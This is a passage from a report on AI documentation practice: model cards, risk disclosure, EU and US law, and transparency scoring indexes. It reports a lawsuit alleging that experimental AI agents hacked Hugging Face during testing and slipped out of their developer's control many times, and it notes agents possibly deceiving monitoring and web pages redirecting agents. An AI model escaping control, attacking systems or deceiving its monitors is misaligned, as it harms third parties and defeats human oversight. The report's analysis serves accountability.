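The software is safest to use for facts that someone can check quickly, such as the licence or the number of parameters. For the risk section, it can collect relevant passages and list the questions they don't answer. Zhang and colleagues' system attaches a quotation, a source and a confidence rating to each draft entry, so a reviewer can see where a claim came from. If the software finds no supporting passage, the developer should leave the field empty until someone has an answer. Zhang and colleagues also recommend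 treating automatically generated cards as drafts that people must check.

### Evaluation, leaderboards and risk sections

Developers who report how well a model performs are also more likely to write about its risks. Chakraborti and colleagues studied this in 7,092 open-source models on Hugging Face whose size and training data were public. (The paper's abstract gives the number as 7,902, probably because two digits were swapped.) About 23% of the model cards reported an evaluation and 8% documented risks. The researchers screened out placeholder text but did not assess the quality of the remaining text.

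They fitted a logistic regression, which in simplified form is:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b × evaluation + other factors

Here p is the probability that a card documents risks, and "evaluation" is 1 if the card reports an evaluation and 0 otherwise. The other factors include the model's size, age and popularity, and the size of the developer's team. The estimate of b was 0.913. Since e^0.913 is about 2.49, the odds of documenting risks were 149% higher for cards that reported an evaluation.

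The paper describes models with an evaluation as 149% "more likely" to document risks, but that figure is an increase in the odds, p ÷ (1 − p), not in the probability. If 6% of cards without an evaluation documented risks, the estimate would imply that about 14% of otherwise similar cards with one did, which is still a large difference.

Among models competing for high scores, however, the more accurate ones were less likely to document risks. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face ran from May 2023 to June 2024, ranked language models by their average accuracy on six tests of knowledge and reasoning. Chakraborti and colleagues analysed 789 of these models and found that 8.7% documented risks. For each increase of one standard deviation in accuracy, the odds of documenting risks fell by 53%. For a model with an 8.7% chance of documenting risks, that would mean a fall to about 4%.

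Chakraborti and colleagues favour the explanation that competition leads developers to put their time into scores and neglect risks, and they suggest that leaderboards should measure more than accuracy. But the study recorded what developers had already done, so it can't show that competition caused the difference, or that asking a developer for an evaluation would produce a better risk section.

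Some developers may report both evaluations and risks because they are conscientious about documentation in general. Cards that reported the carbon emissions from training had nearly nine times the odds of documenting risks, although emissions have no bearing on misuse. The researchers adjusted for emissions reporting, but it is only a rough measure of conscientiousness. The template also has sections for both evaluations and risks, so anyone who works through it will tend to fill in both.

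Similar doubts apply to the leaderboard. It may have attracted developers who already neglected documentation, rather than causing the neglect, because people who enter many slightly altered models in the hope of a high rank may never have intended to write full cards. The numbers are also small, with risk text for only about 69 of the 789 models (8.7%). Leaderboard operators could test the effect by requiring a risk section from a random half of new entrants and comparing what the two groups publish.

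### Late and missing documents

A risk section published after launch comes too late for the first people deciding whether to use the model. If the weights are downloadable, the developer can't recall copies already downloaded, even if the document reveals a serious problem.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. The company had described the release as experimental and planned to publish a card when the model became generally available. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking safety commitments it had made at an international summit in Seoul. Google said it was keeping them.

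OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. It said the model was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, and so would not get a separate card. In May, the company published a web page with safety test results for several models, including GPT-4.1.

Both explanations depended on labels that the companies chose themselves. OpenAI reasonably argued that a less capable model may add little new danger, but it could have made that case in a short card with the comparison and test results. A fraudster can use an experimental model as easily as a finished one, so the document should be ready when people outside the company first get access, whatever the company calls the release.

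The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for safety results in a much larger group of 857 models, which nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to The Indian Express, only 31 releases (3.6%) had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to a specific model. For nine of those 31 (1.1% of all 857), the result was available at or before launch.

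SemiAnalysis counted results on topics such as harmful output, privacy and resistance to jailbreaks as safety disclosure, but not general claims that a developer had tested a model or trained it to be safe. This is a sensible test of specificity. The firm found no safety disclosure for 813 releases, though the developers may have tested some of them privately.

The count gives equal weight to every release. If a developer publishes ten sizes of a model and tests only the largest, it gets a low score even though that test may cover the most serious risks. The companies averaged about 95 releases each, so the total may well include many minor versions. Weighting releases by capability or number of users could give quite different results. But SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering cyber attacks, biological risks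 and loss of control.

The report gave no comparable figures for American developers, so it can't show how much the two countries differ. Leading American companies have published system cards for some of their major models, but a fair comparison would also have to include their minor releases. GPT-4.1, for example, would count as a release without a result at launch, unless OpenAI had published one elsewhere.

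A developer that can't finish every test before release can publish a short, dated card on release day. The card should list the missing tests, the reasons they are missing and the date the results are expected. Readers can then treat the gaps as unknown risks, and they will notice if the results are late.

### When the model changes

A test result applies to the version the developer tested, with the safeguards active at the time. People then fine-tune the model, compress it to run on a smaller machine or connect it to other software. Some of the original documentation will still be accurate, but readers can't tell which parts from the text alone.

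| Change | What probably still holds | What needs checking again |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on new data | The description of the original training data | Refusals, new abilities and any misuse the new data make easier |
| Merging two models | The history of each model | Almost all behaviour, including weaknesses that neither model had alone |
| Compression | The list of intended uses and foreseeable misuses | Error rates, especially in languages the model already handled badly |
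| A new filter on an online service | Tests of the model without safeguards | Every figure for how much misuse gets through |
| Access to tools such as email or a browser | Knowledge and language skills | What the system can do without approval, and whether a web page can redirect it |

Fine-tuning needs particular care because it can weaken a model's trained refusals even when the new data are harmless. Suppose a theatre company fine-tunes a chatbot on old plays, and the original card reports that the chatbot refused 92% of requests for scam messages. The company can't report that figure for its own version. It could test 40 of the same requests on the new version and report the result, or state that it has not tested refusals since fine-tuning.

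A derivative model's card should name the exact version the model is based on, link to that version's card and describe the differences. A link is better than a copy because a copy won't include later corrections. For example, if the developer of an original voice model discovers that telephone compression destroys its watermark, the recommendation to use the watermark may remain in dozens of copied cards.

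Developers of original models can help by numbering their versions and keeping a changelog. Anthropic keeps one, so anyone who quoted the mistaken risk rating in its June 2026 card could find the correction. Online services need the same record because the company can change a model or filter without the customer installing anything. For example, a bank that tested a service in March may be using a different system by May.

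The largest change may be turning a model into an agent, a system that carries out tasks in several steps using software tools. If a web page contains a false instruction, a chatbot that follows it may give a wrong answer, while an agent with access to a shopping account may place an order. The model could be identical in both, but the agent can do harm that a test of the model's answers would not reveal.

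The 2025 AI Agent Index examined 30 prominent agents, using public information up to the end of that year and correspondence with developers. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no outside testing for 23.

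The researchers judged 13 of the agents to have the highest levels of autonomy, but developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of those. Browser agents, which click links and fill in forms for a user, had the most safety-related information missing, at 64%, compared with 43% for chat agents. Across all subjects, only 198 of 1,350 items (15%) were missing, so developers disclosed much more about other subjects than about safety.

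Leon Staufer, who led the update, complained that many developers focus on the safety of the underlying language model and publish little about the agents built on it. The four agents with their own cards all came from companies that also make the underlying model. Outside China, almost every agent in the index used a GPT, Claude or Gemini model. Many companies can therefore point to a model developer's long system card, although that developer did not test the tools, permissions and memory that those companies added.

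These counts cover only published evidence, so an agent without its own card may still have had thorough private testing. A model's system card can also include useful tests of the model acting as an agent. But a customer choosing a browser agent needs to know how that product responds to hidden instructions in a web page, and the model's developer may never have tested it. Staufer, quoted by the University of Cambridge, warns that a decline in one model's safety could affect hundreds of agents. Agent developers need to repeat important tests whenever the underlying model changes.

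### A working order

The following order would suit a company with enough staff to separate the roles. It begins when the team decides what the model is for.

1. **Draft.** The lead engineer writes down what the model can do and where it fails. A product manager adds the intended users, and someone who knows about fraud or other abuse adds the likely misuses. Software may suggest entries, but a person has to find the evidence for each one.
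2. **Challenge.** A reviewer who does not answer to the launch manager looks for missing misuses and unsupported claims. The reviewer should have access to the model as well as the draft. The drafters reply in writing, and the document records any disagreement that remains.
3. **Edit.** Lawyers and security staff propose cuts and enter them in the log. They can remove a dangerous method, but they can't turn a failed test into a general caution.
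4. **Decide.** The executive who can delay the launch reads the full version and the log, then accepts the remaining risk or refuses it.
5. **Publish.** The document goes online when the first outside users get access, with a version number, a date and an address for reports of misuse.

The company should decide in advance what will block a release, because an objection is easier to dismiss the day before a launch. Reasonable grounds include a serious misuse that no one tested for, with no reason given, a residual risk above the company's criterion, and test results from a different version of the model. An unanswered objection from the reviewer should also block release. If the executive overrules the reviewer, the document should say why.

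Some events should reopen the document without anyone having to call a meeting:

| Event | First response |
|---|---|
| A new version, filter or tool | Repeat the tests it could affect before release |
| A confirmed misuse that the document doesn't cover | Add an entry and warn deployers who may face the same misuse |
| A reliable way around a safeguard | Withdraw any claim that depends on the safeguard, and publish the method only if that is safe |
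| More misuse than the document predicted | Return the decision to the person who accepted the risk |
| The review date passes | Confirm each entry or mark it as out of date |

A lone developer can't separate all these roles but can ask one outsider to spend an hour trying to misuse the model. The card can then report what that person tried and mark everything else as untested. For a model that sorts photographs of leaves, this may be more than enough. A lone developer of a voice-cloning model might reasonably decide that an hour is too little and keep the weights private until more people have tested the model.

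Developers should keep old versions of a model's documentation online, with their dates. A company that bought an AI voice service in March needs to see the warnings published at the time, and a woman whose voice a stranger cloned with it in April may want to know what the developer already knew about this kind of misuse.

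## What the law requires developers to disclose

No law obliges most developers to publish a risk section, but there are a growing number of exceptions. The EU, California and New York have passed laws on documentation for certain AI models or systems, and Illinois has a similar framework. A US federal rule on health software has required details of particular uses since the start of 2025. The strictest of these requirements mostly apply to documents for regulators or business customers, while the requirements for public documents are looser.

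### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU AI Act sets separate documentation duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. High-risk systems include those intended for purposes the Act lists, such as ranking job applicants or assessing people's credit, and those that serve as safety components in regulated products such as lifts. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name.

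Article 9 requires the provider to manage risk throughout the system's life. The provider must evaluate the risks that may arise in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse, then reduce them until the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, is "judged to be acceptable". The article sets the same order of measures as the product-safety standards, with warnings last, so a provider who offered only a warning would have to explain why better design and controls were not feasible.

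Under Article 13, the instructions for deployers must describe any known or foreseeable circumstance, in intended use or reasonably foreseeable misuse, that may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants could expect some employers to use the scores to choose which existing staff to dismiss. The instructions would then have to explain when that leads to harm. Article 13 doesn't explicitly require a statement of the residual risk, which belongs in the technical file under Annex IV. That file includes a detailed description of the Article 9 process.

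A provider in breach can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). Giving authorities incorrect or misleading information carries a separate maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

The high-risk duties, which include the EU's clearest requirement to write about foreseeable misuse, do not bind anyone yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the July 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

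### General-purpose models in the EU

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Annex XI lists what the developer must record for the authorities, and Annex XII lists what it must give companies that build on the model. Both include the tasks the model is meant to perform and its acceptable-use policy, but neither covers foreseeable misuse or residual risk. Article 53 also requires the information for other companies to give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from both annexes unless the model poses systemic risk.

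The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model. For these models, Annex XI also requires a detailed description of the evaluations and their results, along with any adversarial testing. Article 55 requires the developer to assess and reduce the systemic risks, but leaves the details to other documents, mainly the safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer who doesn't sign must show that it complies in another way.

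A company that signs the chapter prepares a Safety and Security Model Report before release. In it, the company has to:

- justify in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margin;
- describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- explain how it decided to go ahead, and what part outside evaluators played;
- set out its uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model;
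- report the evaluation results and methods, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

This is closer than any other text discussed here to a full statement of residual risk. A company that called the risk "very low" without defining the term would struggle to meet the first two items. But the Code concentrates on four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. Ordinary fraud would be covered only if a company identified it as a further systemic risk.

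The public may see little of the report, because signatories publish a summary only to the extent needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The table compares the five texts.

| EU text | Foreseeable misuse | Residual risk | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 instructions | Yes | Not explicitly | Deployers. For most listed purposes the provider also enters them in a public database, with exceptions such as policing and border control |
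| Annex IV technical file | Yes, through the Article 9 process | Yes, through the Article 9 process | Authorities and certification bodies |
| Annex XI documentation | No | No | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Annex XII documentation | No | No | Companies that build on the model |
| Code of Practice model report | Only where it could lead to a systemic risk | Yes, with a justification | The AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary |

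Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### California's two tiers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The law covers frontier developers, meaning those who have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

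Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A system card counts as the report if it contains the required items.

| Developer | Contents of the transparency report |
|---|---|
| Every frontier developer | Its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, and any general restrictions or conditions on use |
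| Large frontier developers, in addition | Summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps under their safety framework |

Neither list has an item for foreseeable misuse or residual risk. A smaller frontier developer can comply by listing intended uses and linking to its usage policy. A large one has to write about risk, but only catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

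If fraudsters used a chatbot for 100,000 scams in a year and stole $12,000 each time, SB 53 would not require the developer to mention the scams, even though the losses would come to $1.2 billion. Each scam would fall far below the limit, and people rather than the model would have directed the crimes.

Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. They must send summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models internally to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests. Developers may redact public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the full text for five years and, as far as the reason for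 secrecy allows, describe what kind of information they removed and why, though readers can't check the reason given.

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so the mistaken risk rating that Anthropic corrected in June 2026 would probably not violate it. Large developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty does not apply to smaller frontier developers, even if they break the law by lying about catastrophic risk.

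The ban also works better against precise claims, which the state could disprove by obtaining test records, than against an undefined "very low".

### New York and Illinois

New York's amended RAISE Act largely follows California's SB 53. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

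Illinois has a comparable measure, SB 315. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues on putting SB 53 into practice, describes both states' frameworks as inspired by California's. A document written for one state may not satisfy the others, because deadlines and definitions can differ even where the general approach is the same.

The voice-cloning model could fall outside nearly all of these laws. It is probably too narrow to count as general-purpose, its training would fall far below the computing thresholds, and reading text aloud is not a high-risk purpose. The EU separately requires developers to mark synthetic audio in a form that machines can detect, but that rule does not cover what they write about fraud.

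### Alleged breaches and enforcement

The first public allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that this rating required extra safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

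OpenAI denied any breach. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability, although it had no definitive test and relied on indirect ones. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that it didn't look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

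Under SB 53, the state enforces promises that developers write themselves. Breaches of a precise framework are easier to catch, because a developer with a vague one can argue about what it meant. The law therefore gives developers a reason to keep their commitments vague, unless officials insist on more detail.

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, it was the first lawsuit by a state over the cyber attacks. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint may still rely on SB 53, because the unfair competition law lets the state rely on breaches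 of other statutes.

The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by repeatedly saying it tested models in secure environments with robust monitoring, and that it broke its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a further complaint that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages containing "high-level descriptions" of selected incidents.

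No court has tested these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He also pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack.

Whatever the court decides, the attack exposed a gap in SB 53. A developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, and experimental models carried out the attack during testing. Loss of control counts as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack might qualify under another category, for instance if the agents had deceived OpenAI's monitoring in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, but that isn't clear. An ordinary consumer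 protection law has no such thresholds and can apply to any misleading assurance, including one about fraud.

Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves the state to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the law with ten governance principles and found only partial or vague alignment.

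The Carnegie report gives a more hopeful view. It describes SB 53 as relying on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. But it leaves some basic questions open, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. One of its authors has since joined Anthropic, and another now works for California's Office of Emergency Services. The two views are compatible. SB 53 protects whistleblowers and penalises false statements, but it doesn't require an outside audit, so the checking depends heavily on what officials decide to do.

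### A health rule with fields for particular uses

The US prescribes the documentation fields for some predictive tools in health software. HTI-1, a regulation from the federal office for health information technology (ONC, 2024), sets conditions for certifying software such as electronic patient records. Some of this software includes predictive tools, such as one that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. A developer who supplies such a tool as part of certified software must fill in a set of "source attributes", which the agency calls AI model card requirements.

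The fields cover the tool's intended use, patients, users and role in decisions. Under "cautioned out-of-scope use", the developer must describe the tasks, situations or populations for which users should not rely on the tool, along with known risks, inappropriate settings and limitations. Further fields cover training data, fairness, validation and measured performance. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) notes that the software must give users this information in plain language, on screen or through a link.

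The readers are therefore mainly hospital staff, though developers must also publish a summary of how they manage the tool's risks. The main sanction is loss of certification, which would hurt sales because hospitals need certified software to avoid cuts in their Medicare payments. Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule* reports that certified software supports care at more than 96% of US hospitals.

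A good entry for the sepsis tool might read, with invented figures, "Do not rely on this tool for dialysis patients. In a test, it missed 14 of 40 sepsis cases in this group". A nurse on a kidney ward could act on that. A developer might instead write "Not suitable for all patients; use clinical judgement", which fills the field but doesn't identify a population. The fields concern mistakes by well-meaning staff, so they would not prompt a developer to consider an insurer using the sepsis score to refuse cover, unless someone thought of that as an inappropriate use.

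*Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, the HTI-5 proposed rule page from the agency now called ASTP/ONC, describes a plan to "fully remove" the model card requirements, drop 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven. Public comment closed on 27 February 2026, and on 26 August the page still described HTI-5 as a proposal. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification* advises developers to keep the existing fields until there is a final rule.

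According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, the agency proposed removing the fields because their clinical usefulness hasn't been demonstrated and because White House policy is to deregulate AI. The first reason is a serious one, since information that no clinician reads can't protect a patient. But the fields had been compulsory for only about a year at the time, and a lack of evidence that they help doesn't show that they are useless. Hospitals might also use them when buying software, and a study of clinicians at the bedside would miss that use. Mondaq's *HHS Proposes Rule to Deregulate Health IT and Advance AI Interoperability* notes that the requirement to provide them is among the only federal transparency rules for AI in healthcare.

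### Flexible wording or prescribed fields

SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their risk assessments but sets no minimum level of detail, so they can mostly comply just by including the section. Article 13 of the AI Act and the health rule both require information specific to the system, and the Code of Practice requires reasons as well as results. Even with these stricter requirements, developers will learn that any answer is enough unless a regulator reads the text and rejects weak answers.

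Supporters of flexible wording argue that lawmakers know less than developers and that the technology changes faster than statutes. The Carnegie report warns that acting too early can lock in ineffective policies, while waiting can leave people exposed to serious harm. A disclosure form written in 2023 might have had a field for offensive chatbot replies but nothing on agents that break out of a test. Supporters think SB 53 should first collect evidence about what good risk management looks like, and that lawmakers can write firmer rules later. A California Assembly analysis called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed.

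The other main argument concerns cost. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, said such rules could protect established firms by raising costs for newer ones, but might still be necessary. OpenAI had warned a year earlier that young companies often can't absorb compliance costs.

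Kimura's objection is much stronger against continuous monitoring than against a required field in a document, because a small developer can write "we have not tested this" in a minute. SB 53 also exempts frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue from its more expensive duties, and lawmakers could set a similar revenue threshold for new fields.

Prescribed fields make documents easier to compare. If the documentation for every sepsis tool has an entry on which patients the tool is unsuitable for, a hospital can compare three products and see that one developer has written nothing useful. If developers choose their own headings, the hospital has to work out whether the information is missing or somewhere else. Prescribed fields also make enforcement simpler, because an official can identify a missing item without having to interpret the company's own framework.

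A fixed list of questions can't guarantee good answers, as the blank templates on Hugging Face show, and it may encourage developers to stop thinking once they reach the end. The best compromise is probably for the law to set the questions and let developers choose how to answer them. For each serious misuse, it could require a full model card entry and a statement of the remaining risk. Regulators could revise the list every year or two without rewriting the statute.

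Accepting one jurisdiction's document in another would save work, but it can reduce what the public sees. In a letter to the governor, OpenAI (2025) suggested that California treat developers as compliant if they sign a parallel framework such as the EU Code. The Code's report is far more detailed than an SB 53 summary, but the full version goes to the AI Office. Unless California still required publication, its residents could end up with less information.

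### One generic sentence under each law

Suppose a developer's only text on misuse is "The model may be misused to cause harm, and users must follow our usage policy", with a link to the policy. The table gives the most likely reading of each rule, but a regulator or court could read a rule differently.

| Rule | Is the sentence enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | No | It doesn't describe any circumstance that leads to a risk |
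| AI Act, Annexes XI and XII | Yes, for the item on acceptable use | Neither annex has an item on foreseeable misuse |
| EU Code of Practice, model report | No | It has no risk estimate, evidence or justification |
| SB 53, every frontier developer | Yes, for the item on restrictions | The developer still has to list the intended uses |
| SB 53, large frontier developers | No | It doesn't summarise an assessment or its results |
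| Health rule, cautioned out-of-scope use | No | It doesn't identify a task, situation or population |

A large developer in California might comply with only one more sentence, such as "We assessed catastrophic risks under our framework and found them acceptable". That sentence arguably summarizes an assessment and its result, though the developer would still have to report the part outside evaluators played. But the sentence would be just as true of many other models.

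A more useful summary, also with invented figures, would be "Testers without biology training completed 3 of 12 planning tasks with the model and 2 of 12 without it. Our limit was 6, and an outside laboratory repeated the test." SB 53 doesn't clearly require this version. But a developer who has to prepare the EU model report will already have the figures. It can publish them in California with little extra work, unless they would help an attacker.

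## Scoring a published document

A summary that gives test figures and a limit is clearly better than a sentence calling the risk acceptable. A regulator or hospital comparing fifty documents needs a consistent way to record how much better one is than another. A score can do this, but it depends on the assessor's choices, each of which can change which document ranks higher.

### From a document to a number

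To score a set of documents, an assessor can follow these steps:

1. Choose the items that a good document should cover.
2. Define levels for each item, with examples of text that belongs at each level.
3. Give each item a weight, and explain why some count for more.
4. Have at least two people rate every document without seeing each other's ratings.
5. Publish the scores, the reasons for them and how often the raters disagreed.

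In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They rated each framework on each criterion using seven levels from 0% to 100%. A framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 25% if it gives sparse details, and 75% if it gives substantial detail with only minor gaps. Firm promises score higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider".

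One researcher made the first ratings for three of the four parts, another rated the part on governance, and two more reviewed everything. This takes less time than having several researchers rate each item independently, but a reviewer who has already seen a score may be inclined to accept it. To compensate, the researchers published a quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 ratings, so a company that disputes its score can find the specific points it disagrees with. These explanations total more than 100,000 words, or roughly 130 per rating.

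Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would score 54% overall, a more realistic target than 100%. The researchers disclosed that their organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework that came third.

Weights matter most when scores are close. In this study the four parts count equally, and Meta (21%) scored just above Google DeepMind (20%). If the part on safeguards counted double, Google DeepMind would lead Meta by about 21.8% to 21.0%. An assessor can avoid choosing weights by counting every item equally, as in the AI Agent Index's tally of missing disclosures, but then disclosing a model's release date counts as much as disclosing its worst misuse. It is better to choose weights, try some reasonable alternatives and report whether the order changes.

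### The AI Transparency Atlas

*AI Transparency Atlas* (December 2025) covers documentation about individual models. It includes a review of 100 Hugging Face model cards and an automated scoring system that the researchers tried on 50 models.

The 100 cards had 947 different section names. Information about usage appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and licences under eight. An assessor who looks only for a heading such as "Out-of-scope use" will therefore miss some of the relevant text.

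The review rated each card on 11 categories, using three levels:

- **Detailed:** the card gives specific information, measurements or advice that readers can act on.
- **Mentioned:** the card covers the category only in general terms.
- **Absent:** the card doesn't cover the category.

More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, its evaluation measures and the computing power it needs. About 60% covered out-of-scope uses, and about 20% covered interpretability, or how people can understand the way the model reaches its results.

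The automated system applies the same three levels to a longer list of items. For each item, software searches the web for model cards, system cards, technical reports, blog posts and code repositories. Three language models read the results separately and each choose a level, and the system uses the majority choice. Scoring all 50 models cost less than $3, so a regulator could afford to repeat the scoring every month.

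The Atlas score covers everything its software can find about a model, whereas STREAM applies to a single document. A developer with a blank model card could therefore do well in the Atlas if it had also published an excellent blog post.

The researchers deliberately gave safety topics the largest weights.

| Section | Points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Safety evaluation, such as jailbreaks, deception and bias | 25 |
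| Critical risk, such as weapons, cyber attacks and child safety | 20 |
| Model details | 15 |
| Training data | 15 |
| Intended use, including 3 points for out-of-scope uses | 10 |
| Inputs and outputs | 6 |
| Hardware, software and energy | 5 |
| Risk mitigation | 4 |

Out-of-scope uses and risk mitigation together carry only 7 of the 100 points, so a developer could document neither and still score 93. Describing the model's architecture earns 4 points, the same as describing all the risk mitigations, and describing the training dataset earns 7.

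The weights also suit chatbots better than other models. Sixteen points go to weapons, cyber attacks, hallucinations (invented facts) and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user), which hardly apply to the voice-cloning model. Fraud, that model's most obvious misuse, has no item of its own. An assessor can count only the items that apply, as STREAM does, but would need to add an item for fraud.

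The paper leaves out some details that anyone repeating the work would need. It describes 23 subsections, but its table of weights lists 36. It also doesn't give the number of points for an item that a developer only mentions. A document that mentions every item and explains none would score 50 if a mention earns half the points, but 25 if it earns a quarter.

Using three raters can correct individual mistakes, but only if they make different ones. If each rater is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are right is:

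0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

If three raters are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. If all three always make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 80% of the time. Language models can easily share a weakness, such as mistaking confident technical prose for real detail. The paper doesn't report how often its three raters agreed or compare their ratings with a person's, so readers can't tell how much the vote helped.

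The largest gaps were in reporting on deceptive behaviour by models, hallucinations and child safety tests. Each topic was worth 4 points per model, or 200 across the 50 models. Developers lost 148 points (74%) on deceptive behaviour, 124 (62%) on hallucinations and 116 (58%) on child safety tests. The researchers scored xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic at about 80% overall and most other providers below 60%.

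### Two indexes that score companies

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their flagship models and business practices. It uses 100 indicators, and the maximum score is 100. Thirty-four indicators cover the resources that go into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its distribution, use and effects.

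Only ten of the indicators fall under risks and model mitigations, so a company that disclosed nothing in that category could still score 90. One of the ten covers whether the company has disclosed how its mitigations correspond to the risks it has identified, which is close to what a good model card entry does. Indicators elsewhere in the index cover the acceptable-use policy, how often the company enforces it and whether it reports incidents of misuse.

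*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a results page from Stanford's research centre CRFM, reports an average score of about 41. IBM received 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. The average was 17 points lower than in 2024, but the researchers had replaced many indicators and made others stricter, so the drop alone doesn't show that companies became more secretive. Some companies did stop disclosing information they had previously published. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

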